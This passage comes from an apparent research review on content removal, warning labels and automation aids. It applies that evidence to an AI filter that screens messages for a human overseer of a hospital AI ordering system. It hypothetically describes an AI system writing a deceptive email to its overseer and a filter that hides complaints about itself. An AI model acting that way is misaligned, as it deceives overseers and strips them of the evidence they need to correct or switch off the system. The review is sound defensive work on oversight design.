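They then simulated how illegal content spreads through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal prevented 95–100% of the spread. With an average delay of one day, removal reduced both the number of people who saw illegal content and the number of times they saw it by only about 60%. With an average delay of more than 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the share of illegal content in people's feeds.

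The delays don't represent manipulative content well. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and the average delay for hate speech there was 12 days. Truong and colleagues counted only items that platforms had classified as illegal, whereas platforms classify over 99% of what they moderate as breaking their own rules. False claims about vaccines are usually legal, so most wouldn't be in the data. The estimated effect of delay on exposure also comes from a simulation rather than measurements of who saw the content.

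Still, even a delay of a day or two is serious for posts that spread as quickly as the ones that got Community Notes, because a takedown on the second day would come after most of the reposting.

Strict removal deadlines might not help much. Most platforms report that they typically respond within 24 hours of a complaint, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone complains. Deadlines also encourage platforms to delete doubtful items without checking them properly. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms should immediately remove only the obvious cases, and downrank doubtful ones while they investigate. This seems reasonable, since strong downranking in the DuckDuckGo trial halved clicks on Russian outlets without making them unavailable.

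### What people believed afterwards

None of these studies of real bans and takedowns measured whether people believed false claims less afterwards. The study by Buntain and Snegovaya comes closest, because it tracked changes in people's apparent politics. They had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 US election, and scored 793 of those users' accounts each day by whether the news sites they linked to were liberal or conservative. They compared most of these accounts with Reddit accounts that had previously shared similar news. Reddit users had lived through the same events without a mass ban on their platform.

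Immediately after Twitter's bans, its users shared more extreme news, a shift about the size of the gap between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. In the longer term, they moved back towards the centre. Reddit users became less extreme at first, but their longer-term trend did not change significantly.

Buntain and Snegovaya warn against treating these as the effects of the bans. Their final sample included only people who were still on Twitter more than a year later, so it left out anyone the bans had driven away. And the news people share is evidence of their politics, but not of whether they believe the election was stolen.

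Two experiments measured responses closer to belief and found opposite effects. In Jalbert and Wack (2026), removing plausible false content reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In a survey experiment by Wong and Liang (2021), described by Santos Okholm and colleagues, government censorship made people trust the government less and find the banned information more credible. These results may be compatible, because people can't be persuaded by a claim they never see, but they may suspect the government is hiding something if they hear that it has banned the claim.

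There is better evidence that exposure to propaganda changes how people vote. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places in Ukraine that could receive Russian analogue television with places that couldn't. If reception depended on accidents of geography rather than local politics, any difference in voting was probably due to the broadcasts. The paper estimated that Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the 2014 elections. It seems to have done so by changing people's minds rather than by raising turnout among pro-Russian voters.

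The effect was largest among viewers who were already strongly pro-Russian. It was weaker among strongly pro-Western viewers, and the broadcasts may even have pushed some of them further from Russia.

Taking Russian television off the air would probably not simply reverse these effects. People whom the broadcasts had already persuaded wouldn't forget what they had seen, and viewers would know about the ban and might resent it, unlike people who had never had a signal. If a ban did reverse the effects, it would reduce pro-Russian voting mainly among people who already sympathised with Russia, and it might make the most pro-Western voters slightly less hostile.

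People may also still want misinformation after it is removed. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* suggests that vaccine misinformation had an audience partly because some people deeply distrusted medicine and science. Removing the posts would leave that distrust in place. Banning a few very active accounts could still slow the spread of a particular lie, but people who already distrusted doctors might refuse a vaccine even if they never saw that lie.

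### What the public accepts

Surveys of Americans seem to conflict on whether people want platforms to remove misinformation. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,010 people who used social media at least weekly rated measures against misinformation from 1 to 5. They generally preferred labels to removing posts, showing them less often or banning people who repeatedly posted misinformation. Many thought bans would work fairly well but didn't support them.

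Perceived fairness predicted people's support for a measure about twice as strongly as perceived effectiveness did. People may call a measure fair simply because they like it, so this doesn't prove that making a measure fairer would make it more popular.

In contrast, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, found majority support for removing misinformation. They showed 2,564 Americans 16 invented cases each, varying who had posted the misinformation, how many followers the account had, whether it was a repeat offence and how much harm had followed. People chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% about vaccines, 69% about election denial and 71% about Holocaust denial.

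The difference is probably mainly due to the options people were given. In the second survey, they could only remove a post or do nothing, while King and colleagues let them rate a label separately. Suppose 100 people rank the three options as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Label | Remove | Do nothing |
| 25 | Remove | Label | Do nothing |
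| 35 | Label | Do nothing | Remove |

If these people have to choose between removal and doing nothing, 65 choose removal. If they can choose a label, 75 choose the label and 25 choose removal. Both surveys would accurately measure the same opinions.

The answers about accounts support this explanation. Kozyreva and colleagues did offer something in between for accounts, and a warning was the most common choice on average, at 31–37% depending on the topic. The two studies also differed in the harm they described. King and colleagues asked about misinformation in general, whereas many of the invented cases had consequences such as deaths. Severe harm made people 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post and 19 points more likely to suspend an account. Whether a post was completely false or only misleading had little effect on either decision, so people don't seem to think literal truth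 should protect a harmful post.

Republicans are much less willing than Democrats to remove misinformation. This might be because the two parties disagree about what is false. To test this, *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) surveyed 1,120 Republicans and Democrats and told them that fact-checkers had already found the headlines false.

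| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would have the platform remove the false headline | 69% | 34% |
| Consider its removal censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

The gap between the parties remained whichever party the headline favoured, although Democrats were slightly less willing to remove falsehoods that helped their own side. Appel and colleagues conclude that the parties mainly disagree about whether false content should be removed at all. If they are right, more accurate fact-checking wouldn't settle the disagreement.

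The split may be narrower for other kinds of content. *Illusory interparty disagreement* reports an experiment with 3,357 Americans and concludes that Democrats and Republicans agree on which hate speech to remove but don't realise it. That agreement may not extend to misinformation, because people who would delete a racist insult may still object when a company decides which political claims are true.

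Removal could also make people think less of whoever orders it. In 2025, Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik. The half who were told rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media about 0.09 standard deviations lower, which would put their average rating at about the 46th percentile of the other half's ratings.

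This effect is small and significant only at the 10% level. With about 450 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects roughly twice as large. The drop was concentrated among self-described political centrists, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it may be a coincidence. The survey also took place three years after the ban, when many people had presumably made up their minds about it.

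Even if the effect is real, it concerns people's opinions of the EU. It doesn't show that they trust the remaining news less, which is the harm from removal that worries Harris most.

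## Experiments on alerts and decision aids

Pilots, doctors and air traffic controllers often work with machines that warn them, advise them or act for them. They resemble an overseer more than social media users do, because they have a job to do and their decisions can be right or wrong. Researchers can therefore measure how good those decisions are, which most studies of labels and removal don't do. But nobody in these experiments is trying to fool the machine. A faulty sensor errs more or less at random, whereas someone who wants to mislead an overseer will look for messages that the filter gets wrong.

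### Four stages of help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it.

| Stage | In a hospital, the machine... | With a suspicious email, the machine... |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | draws attention to an abnormal symptom | points out that the sender is new |
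| Analysing it | suggests a diagnosis | says that the email is probably a fraud |
| Choosing an action | recommends a treatment | recommends deleting the email |
| Acting | gives the drug through an automated pump | deletes the email |

The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it can offer a list of options, pick one and go ahead unless someone objects, or decide by itself. The stages are fairly independent, so a doctor can accept an automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment herself.

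A warning label belongs to the analysis stage because it gives an assessment and leaves the reader to decide what to do. An interstitial with a large back button also recommends an action.

Removal is harder to place in the model because its stage depends on the person's job. If the job is to deal with suspicious emails, a machine that deletes them has taken over all four stages. If the job is to decide whether to pay an invoice, and the email is evidence about that invoice, deleting it is an extreme form of filtering, which belongs to the first stage. The model gives no way to rank complete control of an early stage against mild help at a later one. Experiments on later stages are therefore most informative about removal when the person's job is to deal with the suspicious items.

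### Aids that describe and aids that instruct

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared helping people analyze a situation with helping them choose an action. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in a flight simulator, during which the aircraft ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the situation, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. The aids were sometimes wrong, and some of the icing conditions were unfamiliar to the pilots.

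Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

One plausible reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to decide what to do, and while doing so may notice that the display doesn't match how the aircraft is handling. A pilot following a command can skip that step. Unfamiliar conditions would make the problem worse because the pilot has less knowledge to check the display against.

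Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is a demanding standard, and whether a less reliable command display is worth having depends on how much it helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose a pilot handles icing well 60% of the time without help. With a status display, she does so 80% of the time when the display is right and 50% when it is wrong. With a command display, the figures are 85% and 30%. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment, with a small extra benefit for correct commands.

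| How often the aid is right | No aid | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 60% | 71% | 68.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 79.5% |

Here the command display becomes the better choice once it is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right only half the time, the pilot would do better without it, but an equally accurate status display would still help her.

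An aid that is right 90% of the time in tests may be right much less often against messages written to get past it. This is a reason for the aid to describe the situation rather than issue instructions, even when its test results look good.

The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence that wrong commands are dangerous than of how dangerous they are.

### When the machine breaks down

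Researchers have since pooled 18 experiments, including Sarter and Schroeder's, that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently that ranking agreed with the ranking by performance. A tau of +1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse.

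The average correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 while the machine worked properly, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation was also correlated with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). Specialists call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that compared aids for assessing a situation with aids for choosing or carrying out an action. Their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. A likely explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what is happening, so they are better prepared to take over.

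This supports the pilots' results, but less strongly than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The rankings record only which version did significantly better, so a small loss counts as much as a large one. The pooled results therefore show that more automation tends to make breakdowns harder to handle, but not how much harder.

Most of the 18 experiments tested students, who had usually only just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models based on such stages describe how people behave in complex workplaces, and they want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face. Experienced staff might cope better with a breakdown because they have more skill to fall back on, or worse if they haven't used that skill for years.

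A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong answer. If a filter stops working altogether, the overseer knows that she has to read everything carefully, but she gets no such warning when it lets through one persuasive lie among hundreds of honest messages. The experiments on breakdowns may therefore underestimate the risk from errors that are harder to notice.

### What false alarms do

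A machine that only warns people leaves the decision to them, but they may start ignoring its warnings if most are false. Most warnings can be false even when the machine is quite accurate, because what it detects is rare.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest emails. It will flag 9 frauds and about 100 honest emails, so only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. Someone who ignored every warning would be right about 92% of the time, but would miss the nine frauds the detector caught.

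Web browsers offer a good test of this because some types of browser warning are wrong far more often than others. Some warn about sites that carry malicious software (malware) or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). Browsers identify these sites using a list that Google maintains, which contains very few mistakes. Other warnings appear when a browser can't verify a site's certificate, a digital document that shows the browser has connected to the right site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the certificate incorrectly. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings for this reason.

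*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Each warning filled the page, and users could leave or click through to the site.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

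In both browsers, people ignored certificate warnings far more often than more reliable kinds of warning. We would expect this if they had learned from false alarms, but the warnings also looked different and described different dangers.

Chrome's certificate warnings provide a closer comparison, because they shared a design and differed mainly in the problem they described.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time by which about half had clicked through |
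|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by an untrusted organisation | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the more common warnings more often and faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. It could also be because an expired certificate is more surprising on a site that used to work, or because certificates from untrusted organisations are more common on sites where people have little to lose.

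Akhawe and Felt doubt that the importance of the site explains the difference, because the type of problem mattered little in Firefox. But Firefox users saw the type of problem only after they had started to click through, so the more cautious ones had probably left by then. Warning fatigue is still a reasonable explanation, but these figures can't establish it.

Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates comes from how they handled repeat visits. Firefox could store a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome warned her every time. Suppose she obeys a warning on one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. If Firefox stores her decision, she clicks through one of two warnings, or 50%, while the same choices in Chrome mean clicking through nine of ten, or 90%. Repeating a warning that users have already considered therefore raises the click-through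 rate, and it may also make them more careless.

False alarms can also damage trust in other warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues note in *Improving SSL Warnings* that people confuse certificate warnings with malware and phishing warnings, so false certificate warnings can discredit the others. When they redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, they reserved the red background for malware and phishing warnings so that people could tell the difference.

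Technical skill doesn't reliably make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. In Chrome, people using the most experimental version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. However, Linux users ignored fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did, and Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an overseer will take warnings seriously just because she is an expert.

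### Warnings that people notice

Browser warnings can work very well in the laboratory, although many security specialists used to think they were close to useless. In a study described by Akhawe and Felt, Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake shopping emails with links to phishing sites. The phishing worked on 90% of people who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45% of those who saw a warning that interrupted them, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. The passive warning, which did worst, is the kind most like a small label on a post.

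Laboratory studies may also have made people look more careless than they are. In two studies of certificate warnings in older versions of Firefox, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through, compared with 33% in real use in 2013. More than 40% of participants in one of these studies said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Changes to the warning's wording may explain some of the difference. Experiments on headline labels probably make people look more careful than they are, since participants can't scroll past.

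Requiring extra clicks to dismiss a browser warning had a limited effect. Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to dismiss a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see the warning and then complete whatever steps it requires. Felt and colleagues cite evidence that hiding the option to proceed reduces click-throughs by only 2–15%, depending on how complicated each extra step is.

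Few people look for more information either. Users clicked "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". The warning itself should therefore include any explanation people need to make their decision.

### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Akhawe and Felt describe two views of the purpose of certificate warnings. One is that warnings should turn everyone away, even when they are false alarms, so that site owners have a reason to fix their certificates. The other is that warnings should give people enough information to recognise a false alarm and continue to the site. Choosing between these views is much like choosing between deciding for an overseer and informing her.

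Felt and colleagues wanted a warning that people would understand, or at least obey. They replaced Chrome's technical explanation with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. They also made the button for going back to safety bright blue and changed the link for continuing to grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

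To separate the effects of the words and the design, they randomly assigned people using test versions of Chrome to different warnings.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new text added only about one percentage point, while the new design added 26. After Google put the new warning in the standard version of Chrome, users obeyed 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The rate was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the increase.

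People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one, however. Felt and colleagues tested both texts by having internet users answer questions in exchange for free access to a website. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, with two possible answers, malware on their computer or a hacker reading their messages. With the old text, 37.7% correctly chose the hacker. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is no better than guessing.

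Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, whichever text they saw. Most chose "All of the above", which included the documents on their own computer.

People thought a hacker was more likely to see their bank balance if they ignored a warning while paying bills than to see their viewing history if they ignored one while watching films. Felt and colleagues take this as a sign that people can judge when a warning is likely to be real, since banks rarely misconfigure their certificates. But people may simply think that hackers care more about money than films.

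It is also unclear whether the redesign improved people's decisions, because Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were real. If 10 in every 1,000 were real, and people obeyed real and false warnings equally often, the new design would protect about 3 more people from an attack and turn away about 270 more from harmless sites. That could still be worthwhile, since losing a bank password is much worse than missing a web page. But people would only be obeying more warnings, not getting better at telling real ones from false ones, and a warning with that effect is never the best choice in the earlier model.

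Browsers block some sites outright when an attack is certain. Chrome also allowed no exceptions for certificate problems on some sites with important private data, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Users could not bypass about a fifth of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. People therefore get a choice mainly when a false alarm is more likely or a mistake would do less harm.

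In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the redesign moved Chrome's warning from analysing the danger towards choosing what to do about it. A blue button is much gentler than a command to a pilot, and people could still click through the warning. But someone who obeys the warning because of the button, without knowing what the danger is, has little chance of noticing when it is wrong.

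## Designing an AI filter that informs an overseer

Suppose Millbrook Hospital uses an AI system to order its medicines, and one staff member oversees it. She can approve its orders, change them or switch the system off. A filter screens emails, web pages and reports from other AI systems before she reads them. A supplier writes to her: "Regulators in two countries have recalled your usual flu vaccine. Approve our replacement by 5 p.m. or you will have no stock this winter." No regulator has recalled anything, and the supplier made up the deadline.

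The filter could respond in five ways.

| Design | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|
| Annotate with reasons | The email, with the deadline highlighted and a note that it creates pressure and has no basis in the contract |
| Append a rebuttal | The email, followed by a note that neither regulator lists a recall and that the hospital has enough stock until March |
| Brief her beforehand | The email as sent, a month after a short lesson on suppliers who invent shortages and deadlines |
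| Quarantine | A line in a list: "Supplier email about flu vaccine, held for a false claim and false urgency. Open?" |
| Remove silently | Nothing |

Quarantine means holding an item back while telling the overseer that it exists, why the filter held it and how to open it. Of the designs here, only silent removal gives her no chance to disagree with the filter.

### How an overseer differs from a social media reader

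Most of the evidence on these designs comes from ordinary people reading posts. Overseers should be easier to inform. There are few of them, so an employer can train them, repeat the training before its effects fade, and pay for careful checks on each item. They also have a reason to open items the filter holds back, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually don't.

But a single mistake by an overseer can do much more harm, for example if someone talks her out of switching off a dangerous system. Her attackers may also be more skilled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems are now more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations, and raise over three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. It lists influence over the people who audit AI systems among the risks.

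An overseer also needs to know about failed attempts to manipulate her, whereas a social media user loses little if she never hears about a fake post. If the ordering system itself had written the vaccine email, its attempt to deceive the overseer would be a good reason to switch the system off. A filter that deleted the email would protect her from the lie, but it would also hide the most important fact, that the system had tried to deceive her.

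The filter first has to recognise manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that are likely to damage a person's decision-making. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach might tell a client about the proven benefits of exercise and also shame him about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that manipulation can be hard to detect.

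Mixed messages like the coach's are one reason to favour annotation. A note can flag the pressure and leave the evidence in place, while quarantine and removal take away both.

### Annotations and rebuttals

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of annotation. The study had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. About half of the participants saw a notice, after the third reply, that the chatbot could be manipulative, and saw tags on the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what aim it might serve.

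The annotations reduced the average shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's aim from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 78%. This is a large effect, especially since the chatbot could change its approach during the conversation. However, the annotations lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to act on the advice, and an overseer's actions matter more than her opinion of the sender.

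The annotations were also unusually accurate, because they recorded the tactic the chatbot itself had chosen before writing each reply. A real filter would have only the text. When two of the researchers classified 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% is therefore an estimate of what accurate annotations could achieve, and filters may be far from that accuracy.

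Nor did the experiment include an honest chatbot, so it can't show how often a mistaken annotation would make someone reject good advice.

A rebuttal suits the false recall better than the false deadline, because the filter can check a recall against public records. On social media, corrections often arrive late and few people read them, but the filter can put one directly under the claim. Estimates from laboratory experiments range from a rebuttal being about half as effective as perfect removal to nearly as effective. A rebuttal is harder to write for claims with no public record, such as "your finance director has already agreed to this".

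Rebuttals also give the filter a lot of influence over the overseer. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that people may not doubt fluent, helpful text from an AI system as they usually would, and may let the AI judge what is true. He speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, which would put trained overseers at greater risk. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to make the filter's notes easy to check.

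Keeping the filter's rebuttals short would also help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it once it was limited to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words. They attribute much of AI's persuasive power to the quantity of information it supplies. A filter that wrote a long rebuttal to every email could therefore persuade the overseer even when it was wrong. The same finding suggests limiting the length and speed of messages from outside AI systems, which wouldn't require the filter to judge whether any message was manipulative.

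In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) imagines technology companies automatically adding "context" to posts and optimising it to change readers' minds, until it becomes hard to distinguish from persuasion. To avoid this, developers should train the filter to write accurate notes rather than notes the overseer agrees with. The notes should also describe the problem without telling the overseer what to do, since wrong instructions did pilots more harm than wrong descriptions.

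### Briefing the overseer beforehand

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a briefing of a few sentences. Their 3,208 American participants discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that people can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. These warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48%. In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

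The absolute benefit was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments don't show whether a warned person would also resist an honest argument. General warnings have made people doubt accurate headlines and real videos.

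The annotation experiment included a similar warning, so part of its 78% reduction may be due to the warning rather than the tags. The two results come from different topics and chatbots, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much the tags added.

An overseer also can't learn from a briefing which item to doubt. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that people who watched a deepfake without a warning were no more likely to notice anything odd (32.9%) than people who watched only real videos (34.1%). Even with a warning, only 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, PsyPost reports.

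Briefings should still work better for an overseer than for the public, because her employer knows roughly what she will face and can repeat the lesson every month. A briefing helps even when the filter misses something, so it makes sense to use one alongside any of the other designs.

### Quarantine and silent removal

The case for quarantine rests mostly on indirect evidence from interstitial warnings, which seemed to work largely because clicking through them was a nuisance. If an overseer leaves quarantined items closed for the same reason, she will miss honest ones too.

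Silent removal has better evidence, but it comes from groups that never saw the manipulative content and had no decisions to make that depended on it. An overseer does have such decisions to make, and she might take an absence of complaints as a sign that all is well.

Quarantine avoids that problem if the list of held items gives her enough information. But the descriptions in the list must not repeat the manipulative content. If the filter copied the subject line "Vaccine recall: act today" into the list, she would read the false claim anyway.

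### A worked example

The best design depends on how often the filter is wrong. Suppose it screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are manipulative. If it catches 90 of those but also flags 5% of the honest items, or 495, about 85% of its flags are false alarms.

Suppose also that a manipulative item would convince the overseer 30% of the time, and that a flag cuts her belief in manipulative items by 60% and in honest items by 20%. These assumed percentages were chosen so that flags improve her discernment.

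If the filter takes no action, the 90 manipulative items it caught will convince her 27 times. Flagging reduces this to 10.8 times but does as much harm as losing 99 honest items (20% of 495). Blocking, where she never sees the flagged items, reduces it to zero but loses all 495 honest items. The 10 manipulative items the filter missed convince her three times in total under all three options, so they don't affect the comparison.

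Let k be the cost of one successful manipulation, measured in lost honest items. The total costs are:

Leaving alone: 27k

Flagging: 10.8k + 99

Blocking: 495

Flagging is better than leaving items alone when k is above about 6 (16.2k > 99), and blocking is better than flagging when k is above about 37 (10.8k > 396).

| Cost of one successful manipulation (k) | Leave alone | Flag | Block | Best choice |
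|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest items | 81 | 131 | 495 | Leave alone |
| 20 honest items | 540 | 315 | 495 | Flag |
| 100 honest items | 2,700 | 1,179 | 495 | Block |

This is the condition under which labeling is best, applied to a filter. With fewer false flags, both limits fall in proportion.

| Honest items wrongly flagged | Flagging is best when k is above | Blocking is best when k is above |
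|---|---|---|
| 990 | 12.2 | 73.3 |
| 495 | 6.1 | 36.7 |
| 99 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A filter that wrongly flagged only 10 honest items could block everything it flagged, even if being manipulated were no worse than losing one honest email. But if attackers learned to get past the filter and it caught only 45 of the 100 manipulative items, both limits would double.

The upper limit here is six times the lower one however accurate the flagging is, because that ratio depends only on how well the overseer's reaction distinguishes manipulative items from honest ones. With the reductions from the deepfake experiment (52% for the fake confession and 30% for the real one) and 495 false flags, flagging would be best only when k was between about 11 and 27.

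The value of quarantine depends on how much the descriptions help the overseer choose what to open. Suppose she opens half of the honest items in the list but only a fifth of the manipulative ones, and treats those she opens like any other flagged item. Quarantine would then be the best choice, better than both flagging and blocking, when k was between about 23 and 92. If she opened both kinds equally often, quarantine would never be best, because it would amount to flagging some items at random and blocking the rest.

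High stakes alone don't justify blocking an item, because they can make honest items more valuable too. If one of the 495 is a nurse's warning that the ordering system has doubled every dose, losing it could be as bad as a successful manipulation. It would be better to set separate limits for different kinds of item, with a much lower tolerance for losing safety reports than for losing sales pitches.

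### Content that might work on any reader

The best argument for blocking is that some content may influence people even when they know it is fake, as the deepfake confession did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments. An overseer who watched a fake video of a colleague taking a bribe might find it hard to work with him normally, even if the video was labeled as fake.

Labels can help people remember what was fake. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes an experiment with labeled real and fake videos of Joe Biden. Participants correctly recalled the source for 93.8% of the statements from deepfakes but only 84.2% of those from real videos, so they were somewhat too ready to call a video fake. A deepfake may still influence people who remember that it was fake.

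Future content might be much more powerful. In Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, a short video can "mind-hack" its viewers, and people need filters to stay sane. She also describes a less extreme scenario, in which someone who talks to an AI system for as long as they like has a 50% chance of coming to trust it above their other sources for at least a few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible well before AI systems could plan strategically over months, but called her numbers "very made-up". She also pointed out that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers.

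No experiment has found content that persuades everyone, and even the deepfake confession failed to persuade about half of the viewers who had a specific warning. But an attacker may need to persuade only one overseer, and can keep trying. In the worked example, a flagged manipulative item still convinces her 12% of the time. If ten such attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. In practice, she would probably become suspicious after several flagged messages from the same sender, which is another benefit of showing her the attempts instead of silently removing them.

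The filter doesn't have to remove content silently, even if no warning would keep that content from manipulating the overseer. It could tell her that it has withheld a video, for example, and allow only a colleague who has no part in the decision to open it. The colleague could then give her a plain written summary.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

The best argument against blocking is that it gives the filter a conflict of interest, because a filter that controls what its overseer sees can hide its own faults. Much of the evidence that a filter works badly will arrive in the outside messages it screens, such as complaints from people who got no reply or a report that the same filter failed at another hospital.

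A filter could withhold complaints about itself without having bad intentions. A supplier whose honest emails keep disappearing might write, "This is urgent. Your filter is blocking our safety notices." The message creates pressure and attacks a source the overseer trusts. Both are common signs of manipulation, so the filter could hold the message for the reasons its developers taught it.

Silent removal also distorts what the overseer learns. In the worked example, she would see 9,415 items, 10 of them manipulative. She might notice some of those 10 and ask for a stricter filter, but she would never see the 495 honest items it had removed. Her feedback would therefore only make the filter stricter, and each time it did, she would have less evidence that the filter was too strict.

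Harris makes a similar objection to content moderation, but an overseer has more to lose. Social media users can often find a deleted claim on another website, while an overseer may have no other source for what the filter removes. She is also the person responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong.

### A list of held items

The simplest safeguard is to show the overseer everything the filter has held, but she may not look at it. Smith and colleagues originally put a panel beside the chat that listed every manipulative tactic so far. Interviews with 12 volunteers showed that people rarely used it because there was too much to read, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary that people could open when they wanted. An overseer would probably rarely use a list with 585 entries for the same reason.

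An employer can require an overseer to read the list, which nobody could require of the volunteers. Even so, the list should start with items that bear on a pending decision and group the rest by sender. Some of the list should come straight from the mail system, such as each item's sender, date and length, so that the overseer has a few facts that a faulty filter can't distort.

### Random audits

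In a random audit, someone other than the overseer reads a sample of the held items in full. This is a good way to measure common mistakes. If the auditor read 60 of the 585 held items, about 51 would be honest, which would clearly show that the filter was holding too much.

Audits are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If the filter had held five complaints about itself, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only 42% of the time. The auditor would need to read about 260 items, nearly half the list, to have a 95% chance of finding one. Reading every held item that mentions the filter and sampling the rest would be more efficient.

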